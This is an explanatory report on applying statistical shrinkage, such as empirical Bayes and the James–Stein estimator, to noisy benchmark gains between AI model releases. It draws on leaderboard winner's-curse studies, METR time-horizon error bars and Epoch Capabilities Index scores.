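# Statistical shrinkage of noisy capability gains between AI model releases

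## Why a large reported gain is usually too large

In statistics, shrinkage means moving an estimate from the measured value toward a value expected beforehand. It is useful when measurements include a good deal of chance, as the test scores of AI models do. When a developer releases a new model, evaluators score it on the same tests as earlier models, and announcements and trend charts show the difference as progress. Part of that difference is real improvement and the rest is luck in the testing. Luck has usually increased the largest differences, so they tend to overstate the real improvement.

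A release is a model version that its developer has made available and that someone has evaluated, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose one release answers 350 of 500 test questions correctly and its successor answers 370. Their scores are 70% and 74%, and the reported gain is 4 percentage points. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. So would a second run on the same questions, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the gap would settle at 3 points over an unlimited supply of questions and runs, then the true gain is 3 points and the remaining point is noise:

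y = θ + e

Here y is the reported gain, θ (theta) is the true gain and e is the noise. Evaluators see only y. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, describes how far a reported gain typically falls from the true gain. Noise in both releases' scores contributes to σ, so a gain can look large because the questions happened to suit the new release or happened not to suit its predecessor. A measurement is unbiased if e averages zero over many repetitions.

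### Regression to the mean

Even when measurements are unbiased, the largest of them can be misleading. The table gives invented figures, in percentage points, for eight releases, each measured once against its predecessor.

| Release | True gain (θ) | Noise (e) | Reported gain (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | +3 | 6 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
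| G | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| H | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The noise averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true gains, so the test is not biased towards any release. Yet A and B, the releases with the largest reported gains, have an average reported gain of 6.5 points and an average true gain of 4. Release C had the largest true gain but ranks third by reported gain. G and H rank last and appear not to have improved, although both did.

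A reported gain of 7 can come from a true gain of 7 and no luck, or from a true gain of 5 and two points of luck. Where true gains of 5 are more common than true gains of 7, the second explanation is more likely. If evaluators tested A and B again on fresh questions, the old luck would not carry over, and the two gains would average about 4. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the late nineteenth century from the heights of parents and their children. The models don't cause the drop, since they are the same in both tests.

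How far the gains fall back toward their average depends on how much of their spread is noise. In the table, true gains and noise vary equally, so the best single rule halves each reported gain's distance from the average of 3. In general, the rule multiplies that distance by w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ and σ are the standard deviations of the true gains and the noise. Halving the distance moves A from 7 to 5, its true gain. Over all eight releases, it cuts the average squared error by half, from 3.5 to 1.75, but it can make individual estimates worse. For example, it moves C from 5 to 4, further from its true gain of 6.

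### The winner's curse

Regression to the mean applies to every row in the table, low gains as well as high, whether or not anyone selects among them. The winner's curse occurs when a result is noticed, published or plotted because it was high. If the news covers only A and B, readers see an average gain of 6.5 points and never see G and H, whose bad luck would have offset the good luck of A and B.

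Statisticians have studied a similar problem in scientific publishing, where attention goes to statistically significant results. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, point out that the guarantee that an estimate is unbiased holds only before the data arrive and no longer applies when a reader looks only at significant results. They proved that these results exaggerate the true effect by a larger proportion when a study has lower power, meaning a lower chance of detecting the effect. Below 50% power, the usual confidence intervals for these results also contain the true effect less often than their stated rate. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selective attention and adds that small samples and small true effects make it worse. For AI releases, this suggests that a large reported gain deserves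 least trust when the true improvement is modest and the test is short.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on public AI leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Their snapshot of that leaderboard had 173 entries. They drew tasks at random from the 500, ranked the entries again on those tasks, and recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times. After correcting for the smaller size of each draw, they estimated that the score of the two tied leaders was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. Removing the inflation lowers it from 79.2% to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%.

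During 2025 the top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, about as large as the estimated 0.9 points of luck in a leading score, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from each rise would still be wrong, because the estimate comes from a later snapshot and because the old and new records are both likely to be inflated, so some of the inflation cancels when they are compared.

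Xu and colleagues also checked their correction on tasks that hadn't been used to rank the models. They randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in half, picked the top-scoring model on one half and scored it again on the other. Its first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before their correction and 0.73 after it. Splitting a test makes it noisier, so the inflation on a full test is smaller by a factor of about 1.4. Halving the inflation takes roughly four times as many tasks. Their estimates of the inflation on the full tests ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the highest on a test of only 50 tasks.

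Selection can also happen before the public sees any score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers, let a few favoured companies test several variants in private and submit only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the leaderboard's scale. Some of that advantage can be real, since one variant may be better than another, but repeated testing can raise the best score even when the models are identical. If a company measures ten identical models with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average be 1.54σ above the true value. A reader who sees only that score and its error bar can't tell that nine others were measured.

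### Systematic error

Random noise changes sign from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may recall answers that it could not have worked out, and its score will be too high on every run. With a systematic error, the equation becomes y = θ + b + e, where b is a bias that averaging over repeated runs does not remove.

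Shrinkage for random noise does not remove the bias b. The amount of shrinkage depends on σ, and a long test has a small σ whether or not its questions have leaked, so the correction may barely change a badly contaminated score. Shrinking toward the average of past gains does not solve this if leaks inflated those gains too, because the average is then also too high. Xu and colleagues list contamination, selective reporting and submissions adapted to the leaderboard as possible biases beyond the one they correct.

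A gain is the difference between two releases' scores, so a systematic error that shifts both scores by the same amount cancels out of the gain, even though it distorts each score. But if test questions leak into the training data and raise only the newer release's score, the gain is inflated by the full amount of that increase.

### Three scales for measuring a gain

Accuracy, the percentage of questions or tasks that a model gets right, is the simplest scale, but it has a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that bad and extremely bad models both score 0% on a hard enough test, and that good and extremely good models can both score 100%. Accuracy therefore separates models well only in the middle of the range, and models pass through the middle quickly.

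The evaluator METR proposed the 50% time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

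Gains in horizon are best measured in doublings, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon among leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With growth like this, the number of minutes gained depends more on the date of a release than on the release itself. Going from 5 minutes to 10 is one doubling, and so is going from 5 hours to 10, though the second adds 60 times as many minutes.

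Counting in doublings also turns multiplicative errors in the horizons into additive ones, as the equation requires, so errors that two releases share cancel in the difference between them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. Random uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because the horizons moved largely together.

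An error that inflates newer models' results more than older models' also inflates the measured gain between them. In 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). A gain measured from an unaffected older model to a newer one whose horizon fell by the full 20% had been too large by about a third of a doubling. Running the tests again would have reproduced the error, because the mistake was in the fitting.

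Doublings are still an imperfect unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. A prior built from gains in the easier range would overestimate the gains of later releases.

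The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many tests on one scale, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the underlying model gives each release a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

so a release whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single value has no meaning alone. Differences do: Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory 10 points are as impressive from 140 as from 100, and it equates 5 points with roughly one doubling of METR's horizon at the time of the index's launch.

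Small gains on the index can be hard to distinguish from noise. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released seven weeks later, scored 162.5. The 90% interval around each score is about six points wide, so a gain of 0.8 points is weak evidence that the later release is better.

### A surprising gain

*The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). The November score was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The eight-point gain equals about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier after September 2024. But the starting score is uncertain, because *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Fable 5.1 a score of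 164, and Epoch AI's scores can shift whenever new results enter the joint fit.

How much of a surprisingly large gain a reader should believe depends on what was reasonable to expect before the measurement and on how noisy the measurement was. No published study appears to have applied a named shrinkage estimator to gains between releases, although the statistical theory is old and the AI measurements are public. The simplest version of that theory assumes the same noise level, σ, for every gain. But error bars widen as a model nears the limit of a test, so the largest gains there may also be the least precise. If they are, the correction has to account for the unequal noise.

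## Where the noise comes from and when it grows

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of its noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates it by treating the questions on a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the earlier example of a 500-question test, the older release scored 70% and its successor 74%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. If the two releases had answered different questions, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the gain would be

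σ = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which comes to 2.8 points. The reported gain of 4 points would then have a 95% interval from −1.6 to 9.6, so it could easily be luck.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from luck in the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from luck in the model's answers. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the total variance. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by running the model several times on each question and averaging the results, but reducing data noise requires more questions.

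Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. Running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero turns every chance of success into either 0 or 1, which removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

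In practice, repeated runs can help less than Miller's example suggests. METR runs each task six times, and GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon in all six runs and another third in none. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. Only about 60% would have been if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts. A sixth attempt at a task therefore provides much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

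### Scoring two releases on the same questions

The figure of 2.8 points is too high for most comparisons between releases, because evaluators usually give both releases the same test. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and much of that luck disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

σ = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two releases' results across questions. With r = 0.5, the error of the 4-point gain falls from 2.8 points to 2.0, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9. With more than two releases, analysts can use a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, gives the same answer as the paired test when there are only two.

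The same error can be written in terms of the questions that changed. Let g be the share of questions that only the new release got right and l the share that only the old one got right. The gain is g − l, and for single runs

σ = √((g + l − (g − l)²)/n)

The successor in the example answered 20 more questions correctly. It may have gained 20 correct answers and lost none, which makes σ only 0.9 points. If it gained 61 and lost 41, σ is 2.0 points. If it gained 111 and lost 91, σ is 2.8 points, the same as for two independent scores. The reported gain is 4 points in every case, so readers cannot tell from the gain alone how noisy it is.

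Developers seldom publish results question by question, but the paired error can still be estimated roughly. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of a single score, which is again 2.0 points in the example. Wang also found that once pairing has removed much of the data noise, the remaining noise is usually mostly prediction noise, so averaging over runs becomes more useful. For two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang puts the error of the difference at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging. Using both methods reduces the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

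### Small gains from large opposing changes

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how many questions get better or worse results between real versions of a model. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the test MMLU-Pro to two pairs of small open models, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. To separate real changes from chance, he used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which therapists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The index is the change divided by its standard error, and a change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

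Between the Qwen versions, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving the reported gain of 2.8 points. Most of the individual changes were large, and half moved the success rate by 90 percentage points or more, taking the model from nearly always wrong to nearly always right or the reverse. A rough calculation from Cacioli's figures gives the Qwen gain a standard error of about one point, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. His Llama results also show changes in both directions, but they are harder to use because the paper gives the number of reliably changed questions as 591 in one passage and 426 in another.

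The losses depended partly on the subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law. Cacioli had drawn 500 questions from each of the four subjects. A test with a larger share of physics questions would have shown a smaller gain for Llama, which is an example of data noise.

Single runs did not reliably show which questions had changed. When Cacioli compared the Llama versions using one run each at a temperature of zero, 329 questions appeared to change, but 83 of those had shown no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. These are small models, and over half the questions were excluded because the models always got them right or always got them wrong, so frontier releases may behave differently.

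### Related questions, graders and test software

Miller's basic formula assumes that each question is drawn independently, but many tests contain groups of related questions. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. METR's roughly 230 tasks also come in about 80 families. METR accounts for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing data and refits the horizon each time to see how much the result varies.

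When an AI model grades a test, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding questions narrows the usual confidence interval but does not reduce this noise, because the score still depends on one grader and one set of instructions.

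The software that runs a test can also affect the score. *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models on the same tasks under METR's own system, Vivaria, and its replacement, Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, a difference of 0.4 doublings, although METR's paired test found no significant difference in its scores. METR also ran three models under both systems on a larger set of tasks, and each model's horizon was nearly the same under both. If an evaluator tests the old release on one system and the new release on another, the reported gain includes any difference caused by the change of system.

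Noise from training is harder to classify. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints, or saved versions, of a one-billion-parameter model from a single training run. Accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points across them. A lucky checkpoint is a real advantage to someone choosing between two releases, because that checkpoint is the product, but the same luck is noise to someone asking whether a developer's methods have improved.

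### Why ability is hardest to measure near 0% and 100%

In percentage points, the standard error of a score is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end. A small standard error near 100% can still leave a lot of uncertainty about ability, because each percentage point represents much more ability there. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it.

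Log-odds put the two on a more even scale. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A small change in p changes the log-odds by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the standard error of the score by this factor gives

SE of log-odds ≈ 1/√(np(1 − p))

The product p(1 − p) is now in the denominator instead of the numerator, so this error is smallest at p = 50% and grows as p approaches 0% or 100%. The table shows both errors for a test of 500 questions.

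| Score | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 |

Scores of 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% have the same errors as 99%, 95%, 90% and 70%. The approximation fails at 100%. A model that answers all 500 questions correctly probably has a true success rate above 99.4%, but the test puts no upper limit on its ability.

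The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same property because it models the log-odds of a score as α(C − D), where α is the test's slope, C is the release's capability and D is the test's difficulty. An error in log-odds becomes an error in capability when divided by α. Suppose a score of 50% on a single test fixes a model's capability to within ±0.75 index points, roughly what a simple fit gives for the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. If scores scatter just as widely at 95%, the uncertainty there is ±4 points. That is probably too pessimistic, since scores usually scatter less near the ceiling. If the only noise came from which questions were drawn, the uncertainty would be about ±1.7 points. Either way, a nearly perfect score on one test gives a much less precise estimate of a model's capability than a middling score does. Epoch AI can limit the problem by including harder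 tests on which the best models still score in the middle of the range.

The noise in a gain depends on where each release falls on the test, so it grows with the gain only when a larger gain takes the new release closer to the test's limit. If a release scores 50% on the 500-question test, successors whose abilities are higher by 1, 2 and 3 units of log-odds would score about 73%, 88% and 95%, and the standard errors of their log-odds would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 to 0.21. But if the older release had scored 5%, a gain of 3 units would have taken its successor to about 51%, where the test is most precise.

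### The width of METR's intervals

METR's time horizons show this with real releases. METR publishes a 95% interval for each horizon, and dividing the interval's width in doublings by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives an approximate standard error:

SE in doublings = log₂(upper limit/lower limit)/3.92

The first four rows of the table use METR's January 2026 figures, from before METR corrected its curve fitting. The last row uses figures from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The standard errors are this report's own conversions.

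| Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Standard error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 0.54 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.93 |

The error is smallest for o3, in the middle of the range, and largest for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of METR's set of tasks. From GPT-4 to o3 the horizon grew by 5.1 doublings, with a standard error of 0.65 if the two models' errors are independent. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 it grew by only about 1.2 doublings, but the standard error is larger, at 1.07, because METR has few tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon.

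Opus 4.5 provides a cleaner comparison because METR measured the same model on two sets of tasks. The older set included 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.90 doublings. The newer set included 31 such tasks, and the standard error fell to 0.54 doublings. METR had mainly added tasks, including the long ones needed to find out what the model could not do.

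To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker on how much each remaining task affected the estimate. Becker said that with one task more or one fewer, METR might have measured 8 or 20 hours instead of its original estimate of about 14.5 hours.

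GPT-4's error is harder to explain, since METR has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than 3.5 minutes. A likely reason is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found. A small difference in the success rate in that range can therefore change the estimated horizon a lot.

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, so a single standard error understates the chance that the horizon is much longer than reported. METR also calculates each release's interval separately, although the releases attempt largely the same tasks. As with paired test scores, errors that two releases share cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the errors of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain would be 0.81 doublings instead of 1.07. Estimating that correlation requires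 more than METR's published intervals.

### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. In a March 2026 research note, METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task while being timed, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Long tasks depend most on such estimates. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

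This noise does not average out at the top of the range. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, for the same reason that the largest reported gains tend to be too large. A model that solves them gets credit for harder work than it has done, so its horizon is overestimated. Random errors in the task lengths therefore become a bias in the horizon (b in the earlier equation), mainly for the most capable releases.

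METR estimated the bias with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added several amounts of extra noise to the task lengths and refitted the horizons on 200 altered datasets for each amount. Horizons for the strongest models rose as the noise increased, and METR extrapolated that trend back to zero noise. With its standard curve, this cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. Overall, METR estimated a reduction of roughly 25% to 40%, or 0.4 to 0.7 doublings. The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would reduce a measured gain from one of them to Opus 4.6 by nearly the full reduction in Opus 4.6's horizon.

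The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates the trend beyond the range of the data. When METR added as much noise as it believed was already there, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. A simpler check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

The same note compared horizons on all tasks with horizons on private tasks only. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects the result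 shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon. If so, the 40% drop reflects data noise at the upper end of the test's range and is not evidence of a leak.

Applying both adjustments lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, which matches METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, made using all tasks and no noise correction. The same adjustments would probably lower Opus 4.5's horizon too, so Opus 4.6 may still be better. But the reported gain, which was more than a doubling, is clearly sensitive to reasonable choices about the data.

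METR averages only people's successful attempts at a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. A robustness check that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026 also counted the failed attempts. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR's noise correction moved them in the opposite direction. Counting failures affects gains less than the horizons themselves. Even if one release's horizon rose by 28% and another's by 47%, the gain between them would change by only 0.2 doublings.

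ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time hardly changes is compatible with METR's warnings, because the two concern different quantities. The doubling time summarises many releases, most of them well inside the range of the tasks, while METR's largest corrections affect the newest release. The long-run trend can therefore be reliable even when the latest gain is not. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. This possible bias has not been tested.

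By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by estimating each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it and each system's ability from which tasks it had solved, then fitting a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. The curve is close to a straight line outside that stretch. They estimate that a release with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to solve a task of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon, although its horizon is almost two doublings longer.

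When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's horizons, the two sets were almost identical, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and because it fits each model to all the tasks at once, the flat stretch has little influence on the result. A doubling in METR's published figures therefore corresponds to a fairly constant step in ability, even where the stated number of minutes is wrong. Unequal doublings are a more serious problem for horizons calculated with the flexible curve, which follow human time more closely. Neither method can show how difficulty changes beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end.

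## How shrinkage works when every gain is measured equally well

The weight w from the earlier example of eight releases follows from two assumptions. The first is that true gains follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This distribution, called the prior, describes what a reader should expect before seeing a new result. The second is that the test adds normal noise with mean zero and the same standard deviation, σ, for every release. Real error bars vary between releases, as METR's do, but a single σ makes the formulas easier to follow.

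### Deriving the weight

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true gain after a measurement. This probability is proportional to the prior probability of that true gain, multiplied by the probability of getting the reported gain if it were the truth. With two normal distributions, the product is proportional to

exp(−(θ − m)²/(2τ²) − (y − θ)²/(2σ²))

The first term makes true gains far from the prior mean unlikely, and the second does the same for true gains far from the reported one. At the most probable true gain, the two pulls balance:

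(θ − m)/τ² = (y − θ)/σ²

Solving for θ gives the estimate

m + w(y − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The product is also a normal curve, so this value is its mean as well as its peak. The difference y − m is the surprise in the result, and w is the share of it that the estimate includes. When true gains vary much more than the test's noise, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the reported gain; when they vary much less, w is close to 0 and the estimate stays near m.

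The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of σ√w, which is smaller than both σ and τ. In the earlier example of two releases that answered the same 500 questions, the reported gain was 4 points and σ was 2. Suppose we estimate from past gains that m = 2 and τ = 2. The table shows what a reader should conclude from a reported gain of 4 points on tests of three different lengths.

| Questions | σ | w | Estimated gain | Remaining standard deviation |
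|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

For the 500-question test, the 95% interval now runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, compared with 0.1 to 7.9 from the test alone. Nearly all the change is at the upper end, because the prior makes a gain of 7 or 8 points implausible.

If the prior is right, the shrunken estimates have a mean squared error of wσ². The raw gains have a mean squared error of σ², and guessing m every time gives τ². With 500 questions these are 2, 4 and 4, so combining the prior and the test halves the mean squared error of using either alone.

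This average hides differences between releases. For a release whose true gain is θ, the mean squared error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(θ − m)²

The first part comes from noise, and shrinkage reduces it. The second is the square of the bias that shrinkage introduces, and it grows as the true gain gets further from m. Shrinkage reduces the expected error when the true gain is within √(σ² + 2τ²) of m and increases it when the gain is further away. In the 500-question example that distance is about 3.5 points, so shrinkage helps with true gains between −1.5 and 5.5. About 92% of releases would fall in that range if the prior were right.

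Shrunken gains are also less spread out than true gains, with a standard deviation of τ√w instead of τ, so although they are good estimates of individual gains, they understate how much releases differ. Efron and Hastie, in *Computer Age Statistical Inference* (2016), point out that multiplying by √w instead of w would restore the spread, but the estimates would have larger errors.

### The James–Stein estimator

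A reader rarely knows m and τ in advance. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the collection of reported gains, and the best-known example is the estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. The version that shrinks toward the average gain, ȳ, replaces the weight w with

1 − (N − 3)σ²/S

where N is the number of gains and S is the sum of their squared distances from ȳ. Take five invented gains of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 points, each with σ = 3. Their average is 4, and S = 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 36 = 50. The factor is 1 − 2 × 9/50 = 0.64, so each estimate keeps 64% of the gain's distance from 4.

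| Reported gain | Distance from average | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2.08 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.72 |
| 3 | −1 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | +6 | 7.84 |

James and Stein proved that this kind of estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw values, whatever the true values are. The result requires no prior, normal or otherwise, for the true values. It does require at least four quantities when the estimator shrinks toward their average, and at least three when it shrinks toward a number fixed in advance. The result surprised statisticians because it means that shrinking several unrelated estimates together can improve their total accuracy.

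The estimator works because noise spreads measurements out. On average, it adds (N − 1)σ² to S, so the reported gains differ from one another more than the true gains do. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, gives a short proof that leads to an exact formula for the expected total squared error. For the version that shrinks toward the average, it is

Nσ² − (N − 3)²σ⁴ × (the average of 1/S)

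The raw values have an expected total squared error of Nσ², and the amount subtracted from it is always positive. For the five invented gains, substituting S = 50 gives an estimated total of 38.5 instead of 45, a 14% reduction. The reduction would be larger if the gains were closer together or if there were more of them.

Efron's best-known example uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. He treated their averages over the rest of the season, about 370 more attempts each, as the truth. The James–Stein estimates kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the overall average, and their total squared error was 72% lower than the early averages' error. For 16 of the 18 players, the James–Stein estimate was closer to the later average than the early average was.

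The theorem did not guarantee an improvement for any particular player. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), which covers the same estimator in online experiments, calls the guarantee "collective." It also cautions that metrics from one experiment can be correlated and have unequal variances, so the theorem applies only approximately. The same is true of gains between AI releases, because the errors in consecutive gains are negatively correlated. A lucky score for one release makes its own gain too high and its successor's gain too low.

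### Why a few releases give a poor estimate of τ

The variance of reported gains is the sum of the variance of true gains and the variance of noise. Subtracting the noise therefore gives a simple estimate of τ²:

τ² ≈ S/(N − 1) − σ²

For the five invented gains, the estimate of τ² is 12.5 − 9 = 3.5, so τ is about 1.9 points. The resulting weight is 3.5/12.5 = 0.28, much lower than the James–Stein factor of 0.64, and it would shrink the gain of 10 to 5.7 instead of 7.8. The two methods differ only in that this one uses N − 1 and James–Stein uses N − 3. The smaller number corrects for the bias from dividing by an uncertain variance. With 100 gains the choice would hardly matter, but with five it changes the estimate for the gain of 10 by more than two points.

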